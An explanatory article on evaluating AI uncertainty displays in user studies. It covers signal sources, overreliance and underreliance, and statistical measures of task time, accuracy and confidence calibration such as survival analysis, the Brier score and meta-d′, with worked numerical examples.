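# User studies of AI transparency tools: measuring speed, accuracy and calibrated confidence as well as satisfaction

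## What transparency tools show, and how they can be evaluated

An AI transparency tool is an interface feature that gives the user information about how an AI system produced an output or how reliable that output is. One such tool, the uncertainty display, shows how likely an output, or part of it, is to be wrong. Researchers test these displays in user studies that measure how long people take to do a task with the help of AI output, how often they are right, and how well they can judge which of their own answers are right.

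One such display shows a medical answer in ordinary prose, with uncertain words shaded in a red that darkens as the uncertainty rises. Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026), in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, built it for an experiment with a large language model (LLM), the kind of system behind AI chatbots. In their example, the model is confident about the general facts but unsure of specific information on listeria, a bacterium that causes food poisoning. Readers can point at a word to see its exact uncertainty value, or limit the shading to words above a threshold they choose. They can also use web links and a search panel before they have to decide on an answer.

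Researchers can easily find out whether readers like the shading. To show that it helps, they have to compare those readers with others who see the same answer without shading (the baseline condition). The shading helps if people reach more correct answers, reach as many correct answers in less time, or become better at knowing when they are right. A display can improve one of these without improving the others.

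### Coverage and form

Uncertainty displays differ in how much of the output a single mark covers. Villavicencio and colleagues made three versions for the same answers. The coarsest gives the whole response one score, shown as a bar whose red part lengthens with the uncertainty. The intermediate version breaks the answer into a central claim and the arguments for and against it, gives each a percentage, and shows them as connected nodes in a diagram. The finest version shades individual words.

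A single score is quick to read but doesn't show which parts of an answer are doubtful. A bar at 20% could mean that one claim in five is shaky or that the whole answer is slightly doubtful, and a careful reader would check different things in each case. Word shading shows which words are doubtful but fills the page with marks. Reasoning alone can't settle this trade-off, and in the 2026 experiment none of the three versions significantly changed accuracy or working time.

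How a tool displays its uncertainty is a separate choice. A percentage or gauge is precise, while shading is less precise but can be read at a glance. A hedged phrase states the doubt in the answer itself, and its wording matters. According to earlier work cited by Villavicencio and colleagues, "I'm not sure, but..." reduced people's reliance on wrong answers, while "there is an uncertainty, but..." was less effective. A list of possible answers conveys more doubt the longer it is, so five possible diagnoses signal less certainty than one. The equivalent in programming is a menu of alternative completions, a design that Vasconcelos, Bansal and colleagues (2023) showed to programmers in *Generation Probabilities Are Not Enough*. Some systems withhold an answer when they are unsure.

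### Where the signal comes from

Behind each of these forms lies an estimate of uncertainty, and designers have four main ways to get one.

Token probability is the uncertainty measure that takes the least computation. A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and at each step it assigns a probability to every token that could come next. To turn these probabilities into shading, Villavicencio and colleagues dropped punctuation, averaged the logarithms of the probabilities of each word's pieces, converted the average back into a probability and subtracted it from 1. Suppose a word has three pieces with probabilities of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.8. Averaging the logarithms and converting back gives about 0.76, so the display would show the word as 24% uncertain.

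That number measures how strongly the model favoured a particular wording, not whether the statement is true. Vasconcelos and colleagues give the example of a new variable in a computer program. The programmer could call it almost anything, so any one name has a low probability, and a user who sees the name shaded may take it for a mistake. A model can also produce a false but fluent sentence with high probability at every step.

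A second source is the model's stated confidence. The designer prompts the model to give a figure between 0% and 100% for its answer, or for each step of its reasoning. This needs no access to the model's internal probabilities, and it can apply to a whole claim. However, models tend to overstate their confidence, including when they are wrong.

A third thing these tools can show is whether repeated answers agree. The system asks the model the same question, or similar ones, several times and compares the meaning of the replies. Scattered replies suggest that the model is unsure. Consistent replies are weaker evidence than they seem, because a model can make the same mistake every time. Each extra reply also takes time and computing power.

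The last source is a separate error predictor, a model used only to estimate where the output will need correction. Vasconcelos and colleagues built a simple one, which they call an edit model, for three programming tasks. They asked nine programmers to fix faulty code written by Codex, an early code-writing model from OpenAI, with six programmers working on each task. The predicted chance that a token needed editing was the share of those six who had changed it, and the display shaded any token that at least four had changed.

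The two signals can highlight quite different parts of the code. One task was to convert a whole number into base 7, and Codex's code had a single visible fault, an extra "0" at the end of every result. The edit model shaded only that "0". Shading by token probability fell on "class", "if", "else" and "return", all of them correct. The researchers had set the thresholds so that both methods shaded about the same amount of text over the three tasks (203 characters against 205). The difference was therefore in where they shaded. The comparison favors the edit model, because it was trained on people's fixes to the same code, an advantage no product would have with new code.

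### Intrinsic and extrinsic evaluation

We can evaluate a signal like this intrinsically, by judging a system's output in itself (for example, how well its confidence scores predict its errors), or extrinsically, by judging the system's effect on a task that people do with it. *Coherent Approaches to Evaluation*, a report on a workshop talk by the computer scientist Karen Spärck Jones, illustrates the difference with machine translation, where the quality of the translated text is an intrinsic criterion and how easily post-editors, the people who correct machine translations, can fix the text is an extrinsic one. Resnik and Lin (2010), in *Evaluation of NLP Systems*, describe the usual extrinsic procedure for a component of a language system, which is to run the whole system with the component, then without it or with a substitute, and compare the results. When the component is an uncertainty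 display, the whole system includes the person who reads it.

The most common intrinsic standard is calibration, the agreement between stated confidence and the share of answers that are right. If a calibrated model marks a hundred statements as 80% certain, about eighty are true. The same standard applies to people when they state how sure they are of their answers.

Good calibration does not guarantee a useful display. If a model answers 80% of questions correctly and prints "80% confident" beside every answer, its calibration is perfect, but the figure does not help the user choose which answers to check. The figure lacks discrimination, the ability to separate right answers from wrong ones. Even a score with good calibration and fair discrimination can fail in several ways when a person uses it.

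Most displays mark words that fall below a confidence cut-off and leave the rest plain, so users may miss errors in the plain text. *Evaluating ASR Confidence Scores for Automated Error Detection in User-Assisted Correction Interfaces* (2025) explains that in speech recognition, a cut-off leads to both false alarms and undetected errors. Even if the confidence scores are well calibrated, a display that leaves words plain when the system is at least 95% sure of them may leave up to one in twenty of those words wrong. Users therefore have to keep checking the unmarked text, which they may not do.

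*On the Benefits of Confidence Visualization in Speech Recognition* (Vertanen and Kristensson, 2008) tested whether marking low-confidence words helps people find errors in a transcript. Sixteen volunteers dictated short paragraphs to a speech recogniser and then clicked on every mistake they could find in the text. In one condition the text was plain. In the other, red underlining marked words with low confidence, with a stronger red for lower confidence. The software corrected a mistake as soon as a participant clicked on it, so the researchers could time the search for errors without the typing that normally follows.

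Overall, the underlining made no significant difference. Participants found 84% of the errors with it and 81% without it, and took 9.7 seconds per paragraph with it and 9.0 without. The researchers then split the errors by whether the underlining was dark enough to see. Participants found 92% of the visibly underlined errors, against 81% for errors of the same kind in plain text. They found 71% of the errors without visible underlining, against 82% in plain text. It looks as though participants trusted the marks and read the rest less carefully, so the loss there offset the gain. But only the gain was statistically significant (p = .001, against p = .085 for the loss). This explanation is plausible but not established, because the study had sixteen participants and the researchers split the errors to explain a null result.

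Shading also does not help people who are not looking at a screen. *Using Confidence Scores to Improve Eyes-free Detection of Speech Recognition Errors* (2024) addresses this case, which matters a good deal to blind people who dictate text.

A user who does see the mark may misread it, as with the shaded variable name. Readers also have their own doubts. For *U-Lens* (2026), a project on long LLM answers, researchers asked people to think aloud while reading, highlight whatever seemed uncertain to them, and explain what they made of it and what they might do next. The project divides the reader's work into interpretation, evaluation and decision. A calibrated score informs interpretation but leaves evaluation and decision to the reader.

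Finally, the user may be unable to act. A layperson who sees that a statement about listeria is doubtful can do little without a source to check it against. Even a mark in exactly the right place may not lead to a complete fix. Deleting the extra "0" from the base 7 program made it pass all the tests that the programmers could run, but it still failed in one case that the tests did not cover.

### Usability and reliance

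An extrinsic evaluation needs a definition of success. ISO's *Ergonomics of human-system interaction* (2018), the international standard also known as ISO 9241-11, divides usability into three parts:

- effectiveness, the "accuracy and completeness with which users achieve specified goals";
- efficiency, the "resources used in relation to the results achieved", such as time, effort and money;
- satisfaction, the extent to which the user's physical, cognitive and emotional responses meet their needs and expectations.

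For the medical display, effectiveness is the share of questions that people answer correctly, efficiency is largely the time they need, and satisfaction is what they report about using it. Efficiency is defined as the resources used relative to the results achieved, so a reader who finishes sooner by accepting false statements is not more efficient.

ISO also treats usability as an outcome of use for particular users with particular goals in a particular setting, not as an attribute of the product, so nobody can certify red shading as usable in general. A result from programmers with ten minutes per task does not necessarily apply to nurses on a ward.

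None of the three definitions covers how well people judge their own correctness, which is a serious gap for AI assistance. A nurse who is right four times out of five knows when to ask for a second opinion only if she can tell which cases are doubtful. Studies of uncertainty displays therefore need to measure calibrated confidence as well as the standard's three parts.

Measuring effectiveness alone does not distinguish between two opposite mistakes: overreliance, which is accepting AI output that is wrong, and underreliance, which is rejecting AI output that is right. Villavicencio and colleagues gave each participant eight questions with two possible answers, and the AI was right on four of them. A participant would therefore get four right by either always following the AI or always going against it. A display that only makes people more suspicious of the AI trades overreliance for underreliance,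 and accuracy improves only if people direct that suspicion at the wrong answers. In the baseline condition, people accepted about half of the AI's wrong answers and rejected nearly a fifth of its right ones, so there was room to reduce both mistakes.

### Origins

The idea of judging language technology by what people achieve with it predates LLMs. Galliers and Spärck Jones (1993), in *Evaluating natural language processing systems*, concluded that evaluation had to take better account of a system's tasks and settings. They developed the argument into a book of the same name in 1995. Walter's 1998 review of the book, also titled *Evaluating Natural Language Processing Systems*, listed attention to end users' characteristics among its four basic requirements. She rejected the book's view that a general-purpose system must be set to a specific task before anyone can evaluate it.

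In May 1998, the US government applied the extrinsic approach on a large scale in SUMMAC, a trial of automatic summaries with 51 professional information analysts. *The TIPSTER SUMMAC Text Summarization Evaluation* (Mani, House and colleagues, 1999) reports that using summaries instead of full texts cut the time analysts took to judge whether a document was relevant to a topic from 59 seconds to 33, with no significant loss of accuracy. Shorter summaries, limited to a tenth of the original length, cut the time to 20 seconds but reduced accuracy.

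Speech recognition researchers applied the same approach to uncertainty displays. In *Can confidence scores help users post-editing speech recognizer output?*, Endo, Ward and Terada (2002) proposed highlighting suspect words in dictated text and adding a command that moves the cursor to the next one. The controlled test by Vertanen and Kristensson followed six years later.

Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, extended the argument to interpretability, which they define as the ability to explain or present a system in terms a human can understand. They distinguish three levels of evaluation. Application-grounded evaluation tests real users on the real task, such as doctors making diagnoses. Human-grounded evaluation uses simpler tasks, often with laypeople, who are cheaper and easier to recruit. Functionally-grounded evaluation uses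 a formal proxy for explanation quality instead of human participants. Doshi-Velez and Kim consider a proxy most appropriate once experiments with people have validated the kind of model in question, and they leave open which proxies suit which real applications.

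## Measuring speed, accuracy and confidence

Researchers who test an uncertainty display on people must choose how to measure speed, accuracy and confidence. Those choices can make a real effect appear smaller, absent or reversed.

### Speed

Researchers who measure time on task have to choose when the clock starts and stops. Starting it when the task appears on the screen includes differences in reading speed, while starting it after the participant has read the instructions lets people plan before they are timed. The clock can stop when the participant first reaches a correct result or when they say they are finished. A programmer may fix the only bug after three minutes and then spend four more checking the rest of the code. A good uncertainty display might shorten that checking, but researchers would see the gain only if they timed participants until they said they were finished. Some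 participants will stop with a wrong result, so their times mean little unless researchers also measure accuracy.

Researchers also need to decide whether to count waiting time. Villavicencio and colleagues generated all the AI answers in advance, so participants never waited. That makes the comparison fair, but in a product, generating repeated answers to estimate uncertainty would add a delay, which could cancel a saving of a few seconds per question.

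People also take breaks. *QE4PE* (Sarti, Zouhar and colleagues, 2025), a study of professional translators correcting machine translations, logged every keystroke and removed pauses of more than five minutes. Its findings did not depend on this filter. No cut-off is right in every case, because a translator who stops typing for two minutes may be making coffee or looking up a term. It is safest to fix the rule before seeing the data, apply it to every condition, and report the result with and without it.

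In online studies, the researcher cannot see what participants are doing. In *About Time*, a guide for usability practitioners, Rummel recommends plotting the percentage of participants still working against elapsed time. Most people's times form a smooth line, and points that stray from it are worth checking. In one online study, five participants were unusually fast, and all five turned out to have clicked through without doing the work. Unusually slow participants may have been interrupted or had real trouble with the task.

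Even clean task times are skewed, because they can't fall below zero but a few people take very long. Rummel compares the pattern to radioactive decay. If half the participants finish within two minutes, half of the rest finish within the next two, and so on. About 6% would then need more than eight minutes, without anything unusual having happened to them. These slow participants would pull the mean up to about 2.9 minutes, compared with a median of 2.

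Very long times affect the median less than the mean. But in *Another Warning about Median Reaction Time*, Miller disputes the advice to prefer medians, because they can produce false positives when one condition has more trials than another. This imbalance can easily arise when researchers compare the cases where an AI was right with the fewer cases where it was wrong. Many researchers analyse the logarithms of the times instead, which reduces the influence of the longest ones. An employer who pays by the hour still needs the ordinary mean, since only the mean multiplied by the number of tasks gives the total hours.

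#### Time limits and unfinished tasks

Most experiments limit the time per task, often to around ten minutes, and this can hide the difference the experiment is meant to detect. Suppose that, with no limit, five people without a display would need 4, 7, 9, 14 and 20 minutes, and five people with the display would need 3, 6, 8, 9 and 9 minutes. The means are 10.8 and 7.0 minutes, so the display saves an average of 3.8 minutes.

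With a ten-minute limit, two people in the baseline condition do not finish. If the researchers record ten minutes for each of them, the baseline mean falls to 8.0 minutes and the apparent saving falls to 1.0 minute. If they exclude those two people, the baseline mean falls to 6.7 minutes, and the display seems to slow people down.

Statisticians call the two unfinished times censored because the researchers know only that each person needed more than ten minutes. Survival analysis, a set of methods from medicine and engineering, uses this partial information. Medical researchers apply it to patients who are still alive when a trial ends. In a user study, the event being timed is the completion of the task.

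The usual first step is a Kaplan-Meier curve, which estimates the share of people still working at each moment. In the baseline group, one of five people finishes at 4 minutes, which leaves 80% still working. Two more finish at 7 and 9 minutes, which lowers the curve to 60% and then 40%. The curve ends at 40% and does not estimate what would have happened after the time limit.

The method can also handle someone who leaves early. Suppose a network failure at minute 5 cuts off the person who would have needed 14 minutes. Only three people are still under observation at minute 7, when one of them finishes, so the curve drops by a third, from 80% to 53%. The person who was cut off counts only for the time the researchers could observe them.

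This is valid only if leaving early is unrelated to how long the person would have needed. That is true of a network failure but not of giving up, since people who give up would probably have taken very long. Rummel therefore ranks participants who gave up or submitted a wrong solution behind the slowest participant who succeeded.

Researchers often compare two conditions using Cox regression, which estimates a hazard ratio. The hazard is the rate at which people who are still working finish at a given moment. A hazard ratio of 2 means that, at any moment, those with the display finish at twice the rate of those without it.

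*Online and Interactive Bayesian Inference Debugging* (2025) applied both methods to a tool that shows plots and warnings while a statistical program is still running. The study measured how long 18 participants took to find a first fault in the program. The estimated chance of finding one within five minutes was 83.3% with the tool and 5.6% without it. The hazard ratio was about 30 over all three tasks, with a 95% confidence interval from about 7 to 134, but only about 7, 9 and 11 for the tasks taken separately. The tool clearly helped people find faults sooner, but the study is too small to estimate precisely how much sooner.

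#### Time per task and time per correct result

Time per task is the average over all attempts, right or wrong. Time per correct result is the total time divided by the number of correct results, so it includes the time spent on wrong answers. Someone who takes 60 seconds on each of ten questions and gets eight right has a time per task of 60 seconds and a time per correct result of 75 seconds. Psychologists often report the mean time of the correct answers alone. A study should state which of these figures it uses.

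### Accuracy

Overall accuracy is the share of final results that are right. For AI-assisted work, researchers need to split it into accuracy where the AI was right and where it was wrong. Otherwise, a display that replaces underreliance with overreliance, or the reverse, will seem to have no effect.

Participants who saw the word shading tested by Villavicencio and colleagues accepted 89% of the AI's right answers, against 83% in the baseline condition, but they also accepted 57% of its wrong answers, against 52%. Underreliance fell about as much as overreliance rose, and overall accuracy stayed at about 65%. In a separate set of estimates in the same paper, overreliance rose more, from 47% to 58%. The shading significantly increased agreement with the AI overall, but its effect did not differ significantly between right and wrong answers. It seems to have made participants more willing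 to agree with the AI without helping them choose when to agree.

The split also matters because overall accuracy depends on how often the AI is right. In that experiment, the AI was right on half the questions. If it had been right on 90% of them, and people had accepted its right and wrong answers at the same rates as before, overall accuracy would have been about 84% with the shading and 79% without it. The shading would then have looked like a success, even though people's behaviour hadn't changed. People might well behave differently with a better AI, but readers can only do this calculation if the study reports both acceptance rates.

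#### Reliance when people answer first

Many studies ask people to answer a question alone, then show them the AI's answer and let them change their own. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 studies that measured reliance objectively and found that 20 used this step-by-step procedure. It allows researchers to see what the advice changed. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) lists the four outcomes that can follow when one of the two answers is right and the other wrong:

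- correct AI reliance: the person was wrong, the AI is right, and the person switches;
- incorrect self-reliance: the person was wrong, the AI is right, and the person stays;
- correct self-reliance: the person was right, the AI is wrong, and the person stays;
- over-reliance: the person was right, the AI is wrong, and the person switches.

Over-reliance here has a narrower meaning than accepting any wrong AI output, because it covers only people who gave up a right answer. From the four counts, researchers calculate two rates, which *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* shares with *Knowing About Knowing* (2023):

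relative AI reliance = correct AI reliance ÷ (correct AI reliance + incorrect self-reliance)

relative self-reliance = correct self-reliance ÷ (correct self-reliance + over-reliance)

Suppose participants start out wrong while the AI is right in 40 cases, and they switch to the AI's answer in 30 of them. Their relative AI reliance is 75%. In 20 other cases they start out right while the AI is wrong, and they keep their answer in 12, so their relative self-reliance is 60%. An ideal user would score 100% on both.

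*To Rely or Not to Rely?* (2024) adds a single ratio, the rate of following right advice divided by the rate of following wrong advice. In the example, that is 75% ÷ 40%, or about 1.9. The ratio can't replace the separate rates, because users who behave very differently can have the same ratio. It is 3 for a user who follows 90% of right advice and 30% of wrong advice, and also for a user who follows 30% of right advice and 10% of wrong advice.

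The agreement fraction is the share of final answers that match the AI's, and the switch fraction is the share of initial disagreements in which the person adopts the AI's answer. These simpler measures reveal less than the four-outcome scheme because both rise when people follow advice, even if it is wrong. The four-outcome scheme omits cases where the person and the AI made the same mistake from the start, so it would miss the benefit of a display that prompted people to question that mistake. Studies that use these rates therefore also need to report accuracy over all questions, separately for cases where the AI was right and where it was wrong.

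#### Deciding what counts as right

All these figures depend on a standard for which answers are correct. An exact answer key, like the one for the medical questions, is consistent, and a computer can apply it at little cost. But guessing alone gets half of two-choice questions right on average, and much professional work has no such key.

For programming tasks, Vasconcelos and colleagues counted the unit tests passed. A unit test runs a piece of code and compares its output with the expected output. A correct program passes however it is written, but the tests can miss faults, as they did in the base 7 program. The number of tests passed is also a poor guide to how close a program is to working, because a single missing bracket can make every test fail.

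When a task has several acceptable results, as in translation, researchers ask experts to judge them. Sarti and colleagues had additional professional translators mark each error in a sample of 148 segments as minor or major, propose a correction, and score each segment from 0 to 100. Experts can judge tone and fluency, which an answer key can't measure, but they are expensive and disagree with each other. A study should have more than one expert rate the same items, report how well they agree, and not tell them which condition produced each text.

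Planting errors removes the need for most of this judgement. Sarti and colleagues also inserted 13 critical errors into the translations, for example by negating a statement, changing a number or corrupting an acronym. Because researchers know where each planted error is, they can count how many each person corrects. But planted errors may not resemble a model's own mistakes. All three kinds of highlighting in the study marked most of the planted errors, so a test that used only planted errors could overstate how well the highlights work on natural ones. With 13 errors, each one caught also raises a person's score by nearly eight percentage points.

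### Speed and accuracy together

People can usually work faster if they accept more errors, which psychologists call the speed-accuracy trade-off. *On the Utility of Integrated Speed-Accuracy Measures when Speed-Accuracy Trade-off is Present* (Vandierendonck, 2021) describes a widely used model of this trade-off, the drift-diffusion model, in which a person gathers evidence until it reaches a threshold and then responds. A lower threshold leads to faster responses and more mistakes.

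An uncertainty display could save people time by directing them to the doubtful words, so that they find useful evidence sooner. It could also save time by reassuring them, so that they stop looking with less evidence. Both effects may save the same amount of time, so researchers need to measure accuracy to tell them apart.

Some researchers combine both outcomes in one number. The best-known is the inverse efficiency score, which the psychologists Townsend and Ashby proposed in 1978:

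inverse efficiency score = mean time ÷ share correct

Lower scores are better. Strictly, the formula uses the mean time of correct answers only. If it uses the mean time of all answers instead, the score equals the total time divided by the number of correct answers.

Suppose one group takes 60 seconds per question and gets 80% right, while another takes 48 seconds and gets 64% right. Dividing time by the share correct gives both groups a score of 75. As Vandierendonck explains, the score stays the same whenever time and share correct shrink by the same factor, here 0.8. Over 100 questions, the slower group spends 100 minutes and makes 20 mistakes, while the faster group spends 80 minutes and makes 36. Saving 20 minutes may be worth 16 extra mistakes when people sort holiday photos, but not when they check drug doses. The formula sets this trade-off without anyone having considered how much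 harm a mistake does.

*Combining Speed and Accuracy in Cognitive Psychology* (Bruyer and Brysbaert, 2011) advises against using the inverse efficiency score, which is response time divided by the proportion of correct answers, when accuracy is below 90%. Dividing by accuracy multiplies the time by 1.1 at 90% correct, 1.4 at 70% and 1.7 at 60%, so each extra mistake raises the score more as accuracy falls. In data on more than 38,000 French words, word frequency explained 33% of the variation in response time but only 12% of the variation in the score. Accuracy in the medical experiment was about 65%, far below the suggested 90%. Townsend and Ashby, who proposed the score, also warned against using it where people trade accuracy for speed.

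The score also may not reflect speed and accuracy equally. *A Systematic Investigation of Accuracy and Response Time Based Measures* found that, in tests of people's sense of number, it mainly reflected response time.

There are several alternatives:

- The rate correct score divides the share correct by the mean time of all answers, which gives correct answers per unit of time.
- The linear integrated speed-accuracy score adds a penalty for errors to the mean time of correct answers. The penalty is the share of errors multiplied by the ratio of the person's standard deviation in time to their standard deviation in errors.
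- The balanced integration score expresses accuracy and time in standard deviations from the sample average and subtracts time from accuracy.

Liesefeld and Janczyk (2022), in *Same same but different*, defend the balanced integration score for comparing groups of people, arguing that it controls for differences in how the groups trade speed for accuracy. Vandierendonck found in simulations that the trade-off affected all of these scores when it followed the drift-diffusion model. He also notes that the balanced score averages zero in every sample, so researchers can't use it to compare studies. The score gives a standard deviation of speed the same weight as a standard deviation of accuracy, a statistical convention that doesn't reflect how serious a wrong answer is.

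*Further Tests of the Utility of Integrated Speed-Accuracy Measures in Task Switching* concludes that a score combining speed and accuracy is useful only when the two improve or worsen together. But when a display makes people both faster and more accurate, the separate measures already show that it helped.

#### Setting a limit on the loss

It is better to report both speed and accuracy, and to decide in advance which one the display should improve and how much worse the other may get. Statisticians call that limit a non-inferiority margin. For a display meant to save time, researchers might accept a loss of up to three percentage points in accuracy. They would then calculate a confidence interval for the change in accuracy, and the display would pass only if the whole interval was above −3 percentage points.

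Suppose accuracy falls from 80% to 79%, and the 95% interval for the change runs from −6 to +4 points. The fall is not statistically significant, but the display fails the non-inferiority test because a loss of six points is still plausible. It would pass if the interval ran from −2.5 to +0.5. The SUMMAC trial of automatic summaries reported no significant loss of accuracy, which is a weaker finding than non-inferiority because a small or noisy study can easily miss a real loss.

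Ruling out even a small loss of accuracy requires a large experiment. Villavicencio and colleagues had 48 people in each condition, each answering eight questions. If we treat every answer as independent, the difference in accuracy between two such groups is uncertain by nearly seven percentage points in either direction. An experiment of that size could show that a display reduces accuracy by less than three points only if the display appeared to raise accuracy by about four.

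For a display meant to improve accuracy, the margin is the most extra time it may take. For example, a hospital might accept a tool that prevents mistakes if it adds no more than 10% to the time per case.

### Confidence

Researchers can ask participants how likely the AI's answer is to be right, or how likely their own final answer is to be right. They need to compare confidence in the AI with how often the AI was right, and participants' confidence in themselves with how often their own final answers were right.

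Participants in the medical experiment rated their confidence in their own answers at 4.21 out of 5 on average and their confidence in the AI's at 3.41. The gap alone doesn't show that they thought themselves better than the AI, because some gap would appear even if nobody did. The two ratings concern the same answer only when a participant accepts the AI's. Participants rejected about a third of the AI's answers, and in those cases the ratings concern opposite answers, so high confidence in one goes with low confidence in the other.

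#### The Brier score

The Brier score measures how close people's stated confidence comes to whether their answers were right. Confidence is a number between 0 and 1, and each answer counts as 1 if it was right and 0 if it was wrong. The score is the average squared difference between the two. Lower scores are better, and 0 is perfect.

Suppose Ana, Ben and Chloe each answer ten questions and get seven right.

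Ana says she is 90% confident in each of her ten answers, and she gets seven right. Each right answer adds 0.1² = 0.01 and each wrong answer adds 0.9² = 0.81. The total is 2.5, which divided by ten gives a Brier score of 0.25.

Ben gives 70% confidence for every answer. Each right answer adds 0.09 and each wrong answer adds 0.49, for a total of 2.1 and a score of 0.21. He has perfect calibration but no discrimination, like the model that prints "80% confident" beside every answer.

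Chloe states 90% confidence in seven answers, six of them right, and 30% in the other three, one of them right. The seven confident answers add 6 × 0.01 + 0.81 = 0.87, and the three doubtful ones add 0.49 + 2 × 0.09 = 0.67, so her score is 1.54 / 10 = 0.154. Her calibration is slightly off, since her 90% answers were right 86% of the time and her 30% answers 33% of the time. She scores best because her confidence separates most of her right answers from most of her wrong ones.

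Splitting the score into parts shows this. Anyone who gets seven out of ten right and states 70% confidence every time scores 0.21. Poor calibration adds to that figure, and discrimination reduces it. Ana's overconfidence adds 0.04. Chloe's small calibration errors add less than 0.002, while her discrimination subtracts nearly 0.058.

The score also rewards honesty. Someone who believes an answer is 70% likely to be right gets the best expected score by saying 70%, so researchers can base bonus payments on the score without encouraging people to exaggerate.

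#### Measuring calibration and discrimination separately

Expected calibration error measures only the first quality. Researchers group answers by stated confidence, find the gap between the average confidence and the share correct in each group, and average the gaps, weighted by group size. Ana's error is 0.20, Ben's is zero and Chloe's is 0.04. Chloe does worse than Ben by this measure alone, although her confidence is far more useful.

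Measured calibration depends on how the researchers group the answers, and with few answers, chance alone produces gaps between confidence and accuracy. Pooling many people's answers reduces these chance gaps but can hide individual errors. If one person is overconfident and another is underconfident by the same amount, their combined answers may look perfectly calibrated.

The area under the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve measures discrimination alone. To draw the curve, researchers move a cut-off from high confidence to low and plot the share of right answers above it against the share of wrong answers above it. The area equals the chance that a randomly chosen right answer received higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. A value of 0.5 means confidence is no better than a coin toss at telling right answers from wrong ones, and 1 means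 every right answer received higher confidence than every wrong one.

Chloe's seven right and three wrong answers form 21 pairs of one right and one wrong answer. Her confidence is higher for the right answer in 12 pairs, equal in eight and lower in one. Counting one point for each higher pair and half a point for each tie gives 16 points out of 21, an area of 0.76.

| | Stated confidence | Brier score | Expected calibration error | Area under the ROC curve |
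|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 90% on all ten | 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.50 |
| Ben | 70% on all ten | 0.21 | 0 | 0.50 |
| Chloe | 90% on seven, 30% on three | 0.154 | 0.04 | 0.76 |

#### Why a 5-point rating is not enough

The area under the curve uses only the order of the confidence ratings, so researchers can calculate it from a 5-point scale. Measuring calibration requires stated probabilities to compare with the share of correct answers, and a 5-point scale doesn't provide them. A rating of 4 could mean 70%, 80% or 95%, and two participants may mean different things by it.

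In the medical experiment, the diagram of claims and arguments lowered people's average confidence in their own answers from 4.25 to 3.96, while accuracy stayed about the same. The drop was an improvement if people had been overconfident but harmful if their confidence had been about right or too low, and the ratings don't show which was the case.

To measure calibration, researchers should ask participants for a probability: "How likely is it that your answer is correct, from 0% to 100%?" For a question with two possible answers, the scale should start at 50%, because anyone who thinks their answer is less than 50% likely to be correct should choose the other one.

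#### Meta-d′

The area under the curve is harder to interpret when a display also changes accuracy. Easy questions produce many answers that are both right and confident, which can raise the area even if people have not become better at judging whether they are right. Meta-d′ is designed to account for this.

The measure d′ describes how well a person distinguishes two kinds of case, such as true and false statements, relative to the noise in their judgement. Meta-d′ is the value of d′ that would produce the person's pattern of confidence ratings if they used all the evidence behind their answers when judging their confidence. The ratio of meta-d′ to d′ measures how efficiently they use that evidence to judge their confidence. If d′ is 2 and meta-d′ is 1, the ratio is 0.5, and the person's confidence reflects only part of the evidence they used to answer. A display that raises d′ but leaves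 the ratio at 0.5 makes the task easier but doesn't make people better at judging their own answers for a given level of performance.

The ratio can exceed 1 if people learn something between answering and rating their confidence, for example by opening a link. Researchers should collect the answer and the rating at the same point to keep the measure meaningful. Meta-d′ also usually needs a hundred or more answers per person, far more than most studies of uncertainty displays collect. If each person answers only eight questions, researchers can at best estimate it for a whole group, using a statistical model that pools participants.

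## Calculating how much a display could help

Before recruiting anyone, researchers can estimate the largest benefit that an uncertainty display could bring. They need to know how often the AI is wrong, how many of its errors the display marks, how long a check takes, and how much people check without the display. If that maximum benefit is small, even a well-run experiment will show little improvement.

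Suppose an AI answers 100 questions and gets 20 wrong. Checking an answer takes 60 seconds and always finds any error, so the user can correct it. Accepting an answer unchecked takes 5 seconds. A display flags 30 answers, including 15 of the 20 wrong ones.

A user who checks only the flagged answers spends 30 × 60 = 1,800 seconds on them and 70 × 5 = 350 seconds on the rest, for a total of 2,150 seconds. Five errors remain among the unflagged answers, so 95% of the final answers are correct.

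| What the user checks | Time | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 500 s | 80% |
| 30 answers chosen at random | 2,150 s | 86% |
| The 30 flagged answers | 2,150 s | 95% |
| The 20 wrong answers, flagged by an oracle display | 1,600 s | 100% |
| Everything | 6,000 s | 100% |

Checking thirty answers chosen at random would catch six errors on average and raise accuracy to 86%. The real display adds 15 points over accepting every answer, so 6 of those points come from the extra checking and 9 from where the flags are placed. Researchers can separate the two effects in an experiment with a placebo display, which looks like the real one but carries no information about errors. An oracle display, built from the known errors, shows the most that any set of flags could help.

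### Baseline behaviour

The display's effect depends on how much people checked before. Someone who used to check all 100 answers saves 3,850 seconds but misses five errors. Someone who used to accept all 100 without checking takes more than four times as long but ends up with 15 more correct answers.

Most people probably fall between these extremes. Each additional random check takes 55 seconds more than accepting the answer and finds 0.2 errors on average. A user who checked fewer than 30 answers at random will take longer if they follow the flags. A user who checked between 30 and 75 will be faster and more accurate. For a user who checked more than 75, the display saves time but reduces accuracy, because 75 random checks already give 95% accuracy.

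Group averages can hide how a display affects individual participants. If half the participants check everything and half check nothing, the baseline condition averages 3,250 seconds and 90% correct. If everyone then follows the flags, the averages become 2,150 seconds and 95%. The display seems to make people both faster and more accurate, but the participants who had checked everything only got faster, and those who had checked nothing only got more accurate. To predict the direction of an effect, researchers should first observe how much people check without flags.

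### The cost of checking

Whether 15 more correct answers are worth 1,650 seconds depends on how much harm an error does. Suppose each uncaught error takes up 300 seconds of someone's time later. Accepting everything then takes 500 + 20 × 300 = 6,500 seconds in total, and checking everything takes 6,000. Checking only the flagged answers takes 2,150 + 5 × 300 = 3,650 seconds, which is 2,350 less than checking everything, the best option without the display.

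A check is worthwhile if the chance of an error, multiplied by the number of seconds it is worth spending to prevent one, exceeds the 55 extra seconds a check takes. Half of the flagged answers are wrong, so users spend 110 extra seconds for each error they find there. Only five of the 70 unflagged answers are wrong, so each error found there takes 770 extra seconds. Users should accept every answer if preventing an error is worth less than 110 seconds, and check every answer if it is worth more than 770. The flags can improve a well-informed user's decisions only between those two figures. Preventing a drug dose error is probably worth far more than 770 seconds, so a pharmacist checking doses should ignore these flags unless there is too little time to check every dose.

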